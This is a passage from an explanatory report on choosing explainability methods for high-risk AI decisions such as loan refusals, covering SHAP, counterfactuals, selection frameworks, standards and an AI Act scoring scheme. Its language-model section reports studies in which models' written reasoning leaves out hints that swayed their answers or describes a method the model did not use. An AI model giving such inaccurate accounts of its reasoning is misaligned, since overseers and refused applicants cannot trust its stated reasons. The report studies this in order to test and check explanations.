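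*Model type* matters because some methods rely on a particular model structure. TreeSHAP works only on trees and combinations of trees, and Zhong describes a method that uses the leaves of a random forest to propose candidate counterfactuals. Model type also affects how stable explanations are. Chaduvula and colleagues trained two models to recognise IT jobs from their advertisements and compared the feature rankings before and after small changes to the data. The rank correlation was 0.86 for logistic regression (a simple weighted sum) and 0.61 for a small neural network.

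*Access* to a model's internals often depends on commercial terms. Without it, TreeSHAP and methods that trace signals through a neural network can't be used, but LIME and the general version of SHAP can. These two run the model on altered copies of the input and compare the outputs. If the vendor's interface returns only "approve" or "refuse", most of the copies may get the same answer as the original, which tells the user little. If the vendor charges for each run, every explanation also costs more.

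The *kind of data* determines whether a feature attribution means anything, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself, unlike a feature such as savings. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes methods for tables, images, text, time series and graphs. For images, a method can instead highlight a region or show typical examples. Tables can have the same problem if the bank first compresses a customer's transactions into 50 abstract numbers. SHAP can then correctly compute the contribution of the 17th number, but no one will know what that number represents.

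*Time* limits affect SHAP most. With 20 features there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible groups of features, so software usually estimates the contributions from a sample of those groups. But the explanation can be computed after the decision. For example, a bank can refuse a card payment within milliseconds and compute the reasons when the customer asks.

That delay is safe only if the bank has kept the inputs and the version of the model that made the decision. Frequent updates make this harder. If the bank retrains its model every week and explains an old refusal with the new version, it describes a procedure it never applied to that customer.

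The methods also assume a fixed set of inputs and a single output, which a system that writes text or takes actions doesn't have.

### What survives for language models

Suppose the bank asks a language model to approve or refuse applications. The bank can still use counterfactuals by editing an application and running the model again, but one run is not enough. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Feature attributions also remain possible, but Chaduvula and colleagues observe that scores for thousands of separate pieces of text are hard to interpret.

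A language model can also write its own explanation. Many produce a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps written before the answer. The text is readable and inexpensive to produce, so it is the obvious choice for a bank. In ISO/IEC's terms, it may be a justification, but researchers have to test whether it is a rationale.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on them, they must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. One of their examples fails the third condition. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, added 36 and 59 partly by using memorised patterns for sums of roughly that size, but when researchers asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, the method taught in schools.

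### Influences that the text leaves out

The most common way to test written reasoning is to add a hint to a question, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. When the model switches to C, researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues, reported by Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

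Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with published weights. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and depended little on their size. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

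DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference. Classifying the same cases another way also raises the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A bank therefore shouldn't treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of a model. Across the tests, though, the reasoning for a substantial share of influenced answers didn't mention the influence.

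Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Keyword searches are crude, but a gap this large matters for the refused applicant, because the bank would probably send her only the answer.

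### Whether the stated steps do any work

A model's stated reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer and still contribute to that answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes a test that changes a model's internal values at a stated step and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 76.9% of the steps passed. A simpler test that only edits the text gave 88.2%, so it overstated how much the steps mattered. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 54.8% passed, and the rate fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones.

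Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, but they measured something different. They stopped a model after each step of a mathematics problem and let it finish 50 times to estimate the probability that it would reach its original answer. They counted a step as consequential if it changed that probability by more than 0.10. Only about 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps met this threshold when the model ran without its extended thinking mode.

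The two results are compatible. A step can be necessary for the calculation yet have no effect in Du and colleagues' test, because the model would almost certainly have written an equivalent step anyway. Their test finds the steps that change the probability of the final answer, which readers can't easily spot. In one solution, two sentences in which the model suspected a mistake looked equally important. One had no effect on that probability, and the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Even language models that the researchers trained to find such steps did poorly on correct solutions.

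They also gave Qwen3-1.7B, this time in thinking mode, stories about personal conflicts and asked who was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt included a suggested answer, only 15% did. In most of the remaining responses, the suggestion had effectively determined the answer before the reasoning began.

### Reasons for a refusal

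Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested a situation similar to a loan refusal. Small open models chose between short profiles, mostly of films and people, and named a fact missing from a profile they had rejected. Rastogi added a fact of that kind to the profile and asked the model to choose again. If the stated reason had mattered, the model should have become more likely to choose that profile.

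With three models and four profiles, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or with six profiles. In the strongest result, the model chose the rejected profile more often when Rastogi added the irrelevant sentence to it than it chose an unmentioned profile given the same sentence. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

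A bank could run the same test. If a language model rejects an application because proof of income is missing, an employee can check whether the proof is in the file, add it if it isn't, and run the model again. The bank learns more from this than from asking the model whether it is sure.

### The case for self-explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) presents evidence in favour of models' explanations of their own behaviour. Other AI models predicted a model's behaviour better after reading its explanations, which shows that the explanations contain information about how the model decides. Even for the best models, however, the explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

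*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models are better at proposing edits to an input that change their decisions. But guiding a model with a rationale made its edits smaller, more like a person's, and less faithful. A bank that adjusts its prompts until the explanations sound convincing could therefore make them less faithful.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by editing prompts, and finds that tools for examining a model's internals were no more helpful than reading the transcript. For now, changing the input and observing the output seems to provide the most dependable evidence about a language model's decision.

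### How frameworks treat generated explanations

Barez and colleagues recommend that developers keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but test them before relying on them as explanations and report the results. Many researchers do not run such tests. In a sample of 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025, classified by a language model, 21.7% made central claims that depended on the reasoning being faithful. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%.

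Zhong's framework treats any new claim in a generated explanation as a candidate that needs separate evidence. It also allows language models to put existing findings into words, which is safer. Bello and colleagues also favour this use, and give loan approval as an example. A method such as SHAP produces the numbers, and the language model turns them into sentences a customer can follow. The bank still has to check that the sentences match the numbers, but that is much easier than checking whether they match the workings of a neural network.

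### Agents

An agent pursues a goal through a series of actions. A lending agent, for example, might collect an applicant's documents, check her income, request a credit report and then refuse her. If the refusal was a mistake, the error could have occurred at any step, so an explanation of the final output may miss it. TS 6254 has headings for multi-step processing and generated rationales but none for agents. Zhong acknowledges that agents may require applying his framework repeatedly or extending it.

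Chaduvula and colleagues compared feature attribution with execution traces, which log an agent's actions and their results. They ran an agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks, and another AI model checked each trace for six kinds of error. The agent lost track of the task's current state, for example by relying on an outdated booking, in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. SHAP, a feature attribution method, could rank the kinds of error by how well they predicted failure overall, but it couldn't show where a particular run had gone wrong.

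These figures need some caution because the percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, whereas the paper reports 28 and 22. Also, an error that is common in failed runs didn't necessarily cause the failures. Chaduvula and colleagues' practical proposal, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, is to put each explanation in a packet with the evidence behind it, such as the agent's requests and the replies, and with checks of its reliability.

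*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns an agent's trace into a report for ordinary users. The software divides the user's goal into requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent behaved as if it had met a requirement and whether the trace contains evidence that it had. If the agent moves on without evidence, the report labels the requirement "ungrounded". A language model then writes a summary using only the report.

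The researchers compared the reports with ones that human annotators had made from 32 traces of question-answering tasks. For one type of agent, the software correctly represented about 90% of the annotators' entries. A language model that filled in the same form directly from the trace correctly represented about 8%. The software's figure fell to 64% for an agent whose traces didn't show its calls to outside tools. How well a company can explain an agent therefore depends partly on what the company chose to log.

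For the lending agent, such a report could show that it treated the applicant's income as verified without opening her payslip. It would not show whether the payslip would have changed the decision, because the software only analyses the trace. To find out, the bank would have to run the agent again with the payslip's contents in its input, several times in case the answers vary.

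## Choosing a method by question, taxonomy or checklist

After the system has ruled out some explanation methods, a bank may still have to choose between SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals and surrogate rules. Many people choose by convenience. *Position* (2026) reports a survey of researchers and practitioners in which 52.9% cited ease of implementation or documentation as a reason for choosing a method, 47.1% cited popularity, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind the method. All three percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, so the sample may have been very small.

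Several frameworks offer rules for choosing an explanation method. These rules may start from a classification of the methods, the questions people ask, or the properties an explanation should have. Standards bodies have also published procedures for making the choice in stages as a system is developed.

### IBM's decision tree

In 2019 IBM researchers published a decision tree along with their toolkit, AI Explainability 360. The user answers a series of questions about the explanation, and each answer narrows the choice until one group of methods is left. The questions in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* are roughly these:

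1. Should the explanation be static, or should the recipient be able to ask for more?
2. Is it about the data or the model?
3. Is it local or global?
4. Can people read the model directly, does the model produce its own explanations, or is a post hoc method necessary?
5. What form should the explanation take? A local post hoc explanation can use features or sample cases, and a global one can use a surrogate model or a visual display.

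For the refused applicant, the answers are static, model, local, post hoc and features, which lead to the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM). CEM finds the features that are enough to keep the refusal in place and the features whose absence it depends on. The loan officer changes only the last answer, choosing sample cases instead of features, and gets ProtoDash, a method that finds similar past customers. A bank executive who wants to understand the model overall would choose a global explanation and get a surrogate model.

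The tree is quick to use, but its last question is too coarse for the applicant. The paper's own classification puts SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals at the same endpoint as CEM. She gets CEM only because the 2019 toolkit had no other suitable method there. A bank with different software could answer the tree's questions the same way and send her a list of SHAP values, which wouldn't tell her what to change.

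The tree also has no question about access to the model's internals. IBM's software classes CEM among the methods that generally need this access, so the tree could recommend CEM to a bank that can't use it because its vendor's model is closed. The IBM researchers demonstrated the tree on imagined people, not practitioners. They expected a data scientist to usually answer the questions on the recipient's behalf.

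### Question banks

A question bank lists questions people ask about AI systems and matches each kind of question with explanation methods. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) built one by listing what existing methods could explain and writing questions that those explanations would answer. They then interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM and added questions the designers knew from their users.

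The bank has 50 questions in nine categories. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) turns the categories into a guide for choosing methods. The table gives a shortened version.

| Question | What the answer contains | Example methods |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model work overall? | Main features, rules or a tree | Surrogate tree, partial dependence |
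| Why this output? | Key features, a rule the case meets, or similar cases | SHAP, LIME, Anchors, ProtoDash |
| Why not another output? | Changes that would have been necessary | CEM, counterfactuals based on typical cases |
| How could the output become different? | Features to change, or close cases with another output | CEM, counterfactuals |
| How could the output stay the same? | Ranges or rules that guarantee it | CEM, Anchors |
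| What if this input changed? | The new output | Partial dependence, "what if" tools |
| How well does the model perform? | Error measures, uncertainty, known limits | Performance tests, documentation |
| What data trained it? | Source, size, coverage and possible biases | Data documentation |
| What does the output mean? | Its scope and how to use it | System documentation |

The Anchors method looks for a rule that would guarantee the same output for a case. The guide covers ordinary prediction models and favours methods available in software. Five data scientists and researchers commented on the guide, which Liao and colleagues describe as a set of suggestions.

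A design team works in four steps. First, it asks users what they would want to know, why they would ask, and what a good answer would look like. Second, it groups the questions and picks the most important groups. Third, designers and engineers together use the guide to choose methods for those groups. Fourth, they build a design and revise it against the users' stated needs. If the team can't interview many users, it can use the bank as a checklist.

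### A trial with clinicians

Liao and colleagues tried the process in 2020 with a team developing a system for a large hospital. The system used a neural network to predict which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses and collected 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data, and four asked about performance. Those who asked about performance wanted to know which patients the model worked worse for, and nobody asked for a standard accuracy measure.

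For the "why" questions, the guide listed SHAP and LIME, but the team used another feature attribution method because it could reuse code from an earlier project. The users' questions therefore determined the kind of explanation but not the specific method.

The team chose CEM for the questions about reducing risk. Its first suggestions were to eliminate factors such as past emergency visits, which no one can change. One clinician had said in an interview that suggestions must be practical: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers stopped CEM from suggesting changes to a set of unchangeable features. The team then linked the remaining features to things a clinician could do, such as ordering a pneumonia vaccine or referring a smoker to a support programme.

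This fixed the practical problem, but the clinicians had asked how to lower a patient's risk, and CEM shows how to lower the model's prediction. The model can't establish whether a change would help the patient, because that is a medical question. CEM suits a loan applicant better because the decision she wants to change depends on the model.

The trial is the best evidence that practitioners can use any of these selection rules, but it is limited. The team included several researchers in explainable AI, so a less expert team might struggle. Liao and colleagues didn't compare the team's results with those of a team that chose methods another way, and they withheld the final system and the last round of user research because these were proprietary. A second team, working on crime analysis, had completed only the first half of the process.

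There is also little evidence about what lay people ask. The question bank came largely from designers' experience with business software. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023) found only a few papers that had used it to study users' needs, one of which surveyed 20 users of a bird-identification app.

In a newer use of the bank, a language model chooses the method during a conversation, based on the recipient's question. *SimXAI* (2026) turns the bank into 11 functions that the language model can call. One retrieves the prediction, and the other ten answer questions such as why the model made it or how to change it. If the applicant asked a chatbot what would get her approved, the language model would call the function for counterfactuals. It could still call the wrong function and correctly answer a question she hadn't asked, and she might not notice.

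### Six properties of an explanation

In 2025 a group in Prague proposed a rule based on the EU AI Act. Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, reduced 17 properties from earlier research to six:

- *Faithfulness*: the explanation matches the model's behaviour.
- *Robustness*: it changes little when the input changes slightly.
- *Intuitiveness*: a lay person can understand it.
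- *Verifiability*: an expert can compare it with existing knowledge.
- *Actionability*: it suggests how to change the model or its output.
- *Scalability*: a computer can produce it in a practical time, even for a large model.

Faithfulness is always a priority. To find the other priorities, the user assigns the system's high-risk area under the Act to one of four kinds of impact and picks the recipient's role and main purpose.

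| | Properties to prioritise, besides faithfulness |
|---|---|
| **Impact of the system** | |
| Safety | Robustness, verifiability |
| Surveillance and control | Intuitiveness |
| Access to rights or resources | Verifiability, actionability |
| Influence on behaviour | Actionability |
| **Recipient and purpose** | |
| Deployer, to check a decision against expertise | Robustness, verifiability |
| Subject, to learn how to change a decision | Intuitiveness, actionability |
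| Auditor, to check compliance | Verifiability, scalability |
| Provider, to improve the model | Actionability, scalability |

The user combines the properties from both sides and looks for the method that has the most of them and works with the system. Krutský and colleagues give the example of a school considering software that detects cheating by watching students through a camera. Surveillance adds intuitiveness to the list of desired properties, and the school's wish to check the software against its own experience adds robustness and verifiability. If the software is a single image-processing network, the choice may be limited to heat maps. If the developers haven't chosen a model yet, they could build one that first extracts facial features and then looks for cheating, which would make counterfactuals possible.

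The framework doesn't rate individual methods, so the last step depends on the user's knowledge. An earlier paper, *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021), proposes filling such a gap by describing each method in one document and the users' requirements in another, then matching the two. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* uses numerical scores instead.

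Counting properties is also risky because a method that lacked only faithfulness could outscore a faithful one, even though Krutský and colleagues call an unfaithful explanation "useless at best". A method should have to be faithful before its other properties are counted. The researchers conclude that non-experts can use the framework, but they worked through the school example themselves and report no test with practitioners.

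### The applicant's question under each rule

The refused applicant wants both the reasons and a way to get approved. The three rules give these results:

| Rule | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | A static explanation of one output, based on features | CEM in the 2019 toolkit; SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals share its endpoint |
| Question bank | "Why did the bank refuse me?" | SHAP, LIME, Anchors or similar cases |
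| Question bank | "What would get me approved?" | CEM or counterfactuals |
| Six properties | Access to resources; subject of the decision | No named method; verifiability, actionability and intuitiveness favour a counterfactual |

All three rules can lead to a counterfactual or to CEM, a closely related method. This agreement is partly luck, because the tree's result depends on what IBM had included in its toolkit. Only the question bank shows that the applicant has asked two questions and may need two methods.

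The distinction matters in law because an American bank must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and a counterfactual may not contain them. Suppose an applicant's short credit history lowered her score most, but paying off some debt would be the easiest way to get approved. A counterfactual would mention only the debt. The 2020 version of the question bank lists counterfactual features as a possible answer to "why", at least in some cases, but the 2021 guide doesn't. That makes the later version safer for a bank that must give reasons.

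The applicant's path through the six properties leaves out robustness, which seems a mistake. She can't plan around advice that would change from reducing her debt to increasing her savings if her pay rose by 20 euros a month.

The rules give less consistent results for the loan officer. The tree leads to an explanation based on similar past customers. The six properties add robustness as a criterion for someone who checks decisions against expertise, but again don't specify a method. With the question bank, the result depends on what he asks. If he asks how often the model is wrong about applicants like this one, the guide points to error measures and uncertainty, which a rule that only selects explanation methods would leave out.

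### Standards that cover development as a whole

Choosing a method is one step in developing an explanation, and two standards bodies have published guides to the whole process. *DIN SPEC 92001-3*, a free guide from the German standards institute (DIN, 2023), is meant for any domain and sets no requirements.

The guide's process for "explainability by design" consists of analysing the requirements, designing the explanation technically, and validating it. Before this, the guide covers what people need to know when they develop, provide, use or evaluate a system. It also covers the sources of opacity, including technical illiteracy, deliberate concealment and the system's complexity.

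DIN lists seven qualities to consider in an explanation, including fidelity, stability, completeness and psychological appropriateness. A bank could use them as a checklist after finding a candidate method with the question bank. DIN's newer *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (2026) has eight guiding questions, such as who provides the information, to whom, when and with what impact. It applies them to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and to a skin diagnosis app. These questions help a bank define what information it must provide, which it needs to know before choosing a method.

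The engineering association IEEE (2024) publishes IEEE 2894-2024, a guide that links types of explanation methods to the situations they suit. According to *MQG4AI* (Elia, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), a team following the guide decides what to explain, how and to whom over three stages. Developers examine the data before modelling and may build in explanations during modelling. Afterwards, they can add post hoc methods, and customers and the people affected help to evaluate the choice. Neither the guide's table of contents, as listed by DIN, nor IEEE's description of the guide mentions a trial with practitioners.

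### The choice of method as a risk control

Elia and colleagues treat explanations as part of risk management for high-risk systems. Their planning template, MQG4AI, consists of "quality gates", checkpoints where a team records a decision, the reasons for it and the risks it affects. The template lists two risks of explanations: the recipient may not understand them, and they may not reflect the model. To control these risks, a team should adapt explanations to their users, prefer inherently interpretable models where possible, and validate its choices.

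At the configuration gate, the team records five things about the method:

- its purpose
- whether it works with any model or only one type
- whether it is local or global
- the form of the result
- whether it is built in or post hoc

Elia and colleagues suggest SHAP or LIME for a local explanation that ranks features by importance. If a bank described the explanation for the applicant this way, the suggestions would not include CEM or a counterfactual, though they could include them if the bank specified a different form for the result.

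The team then validates the method. For SHAP and LIME, Elia and colleagues multiply a fidelity score of either 0 or 1 by a robustness score from 0 to 1. The fidelity test compares the original explanations with those for a model trained on scrambled outcomes and those for a model with random internal values. If SHAP ranks debt, income and savings the same way for a real credit model and for one that has learned nothing, the ranking can't show what the real model learned, so fidelity and the overall score are both 0.

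To measure robustness, the team trains and tests the model on slightly different portions of the data and compares the feature rankings, giving more weight to the top features. As a rule of thumb, a score above 0.8 is good. If the score is lower, the team should reconsider the data, the model or the method. The team also has to repeat the test whenever it retrains the model on new data.

Multiplication is better than the weighted average in Muhammad and Yow's framework, where good record-keeping could make up for unfaithful explanations. But the fidelity test is easy to pass. It shows that the explanations depend on the model and its training data, not that they describe a particular refusal correctly. The score also summarises many explanations, so the applicant's explanation could be wrong even if the bank's score was 0.95. Counterfactuals would need a different test.

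Earlier work tried the score with three types of model on two datasets. No one has tested the template itself in a real project. Elia and colleagues checked its explanation stage against the IEEE guide and left a trial, perhaps in medicine, to future work.

### What a higher risk level changes

IBM's tree has no question about risk, so a refused mortgage and a refused holiday loan lead to the same method. The question bank doesn't account for risk either, although people may ask different questions when more is at stake. The hospital team ranked the groups of questions by how many questions each contained, so a question that only one nurse asked could rank low even if it concerned the most dangerous kind of error. Liao and colleagues also suggest ranking questions by their value to users and how easy they are to answer. A team working on a high-risk system could also rank them by the severity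 of the harm that an answer might prevent.

The six properties let the choice of method depend on the kind of harm. For example, a safety system needs robust explanations, while a lending system needs actionable ones. The choice can't depend on the level of risk, because all eight areas in the framework are high-risk. A phone contract and a mortgage therefore get the same priorities. Krutský and colleagues say the framework could also work for lower-risk systems, but they don't propose different priorities for them.

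DIN's guide brings in risk earlier, before the sections on methods. It discusses the system's reliability and the stakes when covering when an explanation is needed. DIN's newsletter *NIA Aktuell* (2022) described understanding a model's decisions before use as especially important for high-risk systems. The guide sets no requirements, so higher stakes don't oblige anyone to use a particular method or test.

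In MQG4AI, high-risk status adds validation and documentation. The explanation method changes only if the explanations fail or the team can use an interpretable model instead. The rule-of-thumb threshold of 0.8 doesn't rise with the severity of the harm.

Risk affects the choice more directly in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026), a framework for small devices with little computing power. The designer picks one of three profiles: clinical, TinyML or balanced. Each profile specifies the users, the time available, the expected quality of the explanation and the tolerance for risk. Fixed rules turn these entries into constraints on the candidate methods. Anyone can therefore see how the tolerance for risk affected the result, but the rules will produce the wrong constraints if the designer picks the wrong profile.

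For most decisions about individuals, it makes sense to respond to higher risk by changing the validation more than the method. Someone refused a mortgage may ask the same question as someone refused a holiday loan, and a counterfactual may answer both. But the mortgage applicant could spend years acting on the answer. Before sending it, the bank should run her application through the model with the suggested change, check that she can make that change, and test whether the advice still holds if her income is slightly different. If no available method passes those checks, the bank has a good reason to use a model that people can read.

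## Scoring explanation methods against legal requirements

A bank can use the rules for choosing a method to determine that a refused applicant needs a counterfactual, but not to determine how well SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals would each meet a particular legal duty. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) try to quantify this. They rate ten methods on seven properties, decide how strongly each article of the AI Act requires each property, and combine the ratings with the strength of the requirements into a score from 0 to 1.

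### Ten methods and seven properties

The researchers collected 30 surveys, which together covered more than 100 explanation methods, and set out to keep the methods that at least ten surveys cited. Their list includes SHAP, LIME, Anchors, CEM, partial dependence and surrogate decision trees, along with four others:

- *RuleFit* extracts rules from many trees and combines them with a weighted sum of features.
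- *RuleSHAP* uses SHAP values to steer RuleFit towards the features that matter to the model.
- *ICE* draws a separate partial dependence curve for each case, so opposite effects don't cancel out.
- *DiCE* finds several different counterfactuals for one case.

The seven properties fall into three categories. Faithfulness covers false positives (features the explanation names although they had no influence), false negatives (influential features it leaves out) and completeness. Robustness covers stability (similar cases get similar explanations) and resistance to deliberate manipulation. Complexity covers sparsity and level of detail.

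A rating of 1 means a method lacks the property, and 5 means it has the property fully. The last row shows the weight of each property under Article 86, the affected person's right to an explanation.

| | No false positives | No false negatives | Completeness | Stability | Resists manipulation | Sparsity | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| RuleSHAP | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
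| CEM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| ICE | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| RuleFit | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Partial dependence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Decision tree | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Weight, Article 86** | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | – |

### From ratings to a score

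The weights are based on how the legal expert among the three researchers interpreted the Act. A mandatory property gets a weight of 1, a desirable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. Oddly, a desirable property counts for more than a partly required one.

Before scoring, a filter removes methods whose scope or timing does not fit the legal requirement. Article 86 concerns a single decision that the deployer has already made, so the filter removes partial dependence, which describes the model as a whole. Technical documentation under Article 11 describes the whole model in advance, so for that requirement the filter removes LIME, Anchors, CEM and DiCE, which explain individual predictions.

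For each remaining method, the score in one category is

w = Σ (λₛ × rₛ) / Σ λₛ

Here λₛ is the legal weight of property s, and rₛ is the method's rating for it divided by 5. The overall score is the plain average of the categories that the article requires. For SHAP under Article 86, the calculation is:

- faithfulness: (1 × 1.0 + 1 × 1.0) / 2 = 1.0
- robustness: (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.8
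- complexity: 0.6, from sparsity alone
- overall: (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80

The same calculation for the other methods gives the following results.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Complexity | Overall | Lowest rating on a mandatory property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 3 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 3 |
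| CEM | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1 |
| ICE | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 2 |
| RuleFit | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 2 |
| Decision tree | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |

Sovrano and colleagues list only the top three methods for each article, so readers see RuleSHAP in third place but not CEM and DiCE, which have the same score. SHAP also ranks first for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for Article 11 (0.76), with RuleSHAP second and partial dependence third in both rankings.

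In the complexity category, short explanations score higher under Article 86, but detailed ones score higher under Article 11. The researchers still describe the top-scoring methods under Article 11 as "low-complexity" candidates. One of them is RuleFit, which they rated only 2 for sparsity because it can produce so many rules.

### What averaging hides

Anchors ranks second for Article 86 because its explanations are short, even though it has the lowest possible rating for stability, a property the researchers class as mandatory. The applicant might be told in the morning that the bank refused her because her debt exceeded 40% of her income, and in the afternoon that it was because she had been in her job for less than two years.

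Sparsity makes up a third of the overall score because it is the only complexity property that Article 86 requires. Each of the two faithfulness properties makes up a sixth. Keeping an explanation short therefore counts twice as much as keeping false reasons out of it, which is hard to justify from an article that asks for "clear and meaningful" explanations. Anchors would fall to fifth place if the score were one weighted average across all five properties, or if the researchers had rated its sparsity 4 instead of 5.

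More seriously, an average lets a method make up for failing a mandatory requirement with high scores on other properties, whereas a requirement is usually called mandatory because nothing else can make up for it. The researchers mention "minimum thresholds" for each property, which legal and technical teams should settle before engineers choose a method, but their formula doesn't include any.

If a method needed a rating of at least 3 on every mandatory property, only SHAP and RuleSHAP would qualify for Article 86. If the minimum were 4, no method would qualify, because SHAP gets only 3 for sparsity. A ranking can't show this because it always puts some method first, yet a bank may need to know that no single method is good enough. The bank could make SHAP's explanations sparser by listing only the main factors, but that would leave out features that did influence the score, which counts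 as a false negative. Two of the mandatory properties conflict here, so someone has to decide how much of each the law requires.

The drawbacks of a minimum score are that someone has to judge where to set it and that, on a five-point scale, a single point can exclude a method. For a mandatory property, a minimum still seems better than letting a method's short explanations make up for the fact that they change from one run to the next.

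The scoring formula also inflates the scores. It divides each rating by 5, so a rating of 1, meaning "not exhibited", becomes 0.2 instead of 0. A method with none of the properties would therefore score 0.20, although the researchers suggest reading the score as a percentage of alignment with the law. Starting the scale at 0 would not change the ranking, but it would lower SHAP's score to 0.75 and Anchors' score to 0.60.

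### Where the ratings come from

ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, produced the first ratings. The researchers then checked them against the literature, settled disagreements by rereading it together, and changed every rating. The final numbers are therefore their own judgement, which is somewhat reassuring. However, they don't report how closely they agreed before these discussions, and nobody outside the team repeated the ratings.

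Some judgement is hard to avoid because there is no ground truth for explanations and no standard set of measures for comparing them (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025, *Bridging the Gap in XAI*). But several of the ratings that matter most for Article 86 are open to question.

The stability ratings combine different problems. The researchers define stability as whether similar cases get similar explanations, but they give Anchors, CEM and DiCE a 1 largely because the output can differ between runs on the same case. A bank can prevent that by fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, but it would still have to test whether similar applicants get similar counterfactuals. The case against counterfactuals depends heavily on this rating. If the results justified a 3 for DiCE, its overall score would rise to 0.76, putting it second, and it would also meet a minimum of 3.

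Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP's two 5s for faithfulness apply to exact Shapley values. Because these take so long to compute, a bank that can't see inside its vendor's model would normally use an estimate. If the estimate deserved only a 3 on both properties, SHAP would score 0.67 and Anchors would come first.

It also seems unlikely that ten surveys had already cited RuleSHAP, which Sovrano introduced in 2025. Sovrano was one of the raters, so he was judging his own method. The ratings may be fair, but this is a good reason to have someone else check them.

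The researchers tested how sensitive the results were to the legal weights by raising and lowering the weights by as much as 0.2. The ranking within each category stayed the same. But they didn't vary the ratings, and they reported results for each category separately, not for the overall scores. Raising the weight for a partly required property from 0.5 to 0.7, which is within the range they tested, lifts CEM and DiCE to 0.68 overall and moves them ahead of RuleSHAP for third place.

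They also acknowledge that the ratings are meaningful only relative to the ten methods, that the scores depend on context and careful implementation, and that a high score doesn't prove compliance. They leave trials with legal and technical experts in real deployments to future work. They say users can add a new method by rating it once, without further calibration. This is difficult to reconcile with relative ratings, because adding a much more stable method could make SHAP's rating of 4 look too high.

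### What the score leaves out

Sovrano and colleagues define an explanation as an answer to a question, but none of the seven properties concerns which question the person asked. If the applicant wants to know what would get her approved, she won't learn it from the top-ranked method. The researchers suggest basing the explanation on SHAP and adding counterfactuals or rules to make it easier to follow. This is sensible, but a counterfactual is a new claim about what the model would do with different inputs, and the bank has to check that claim separately.

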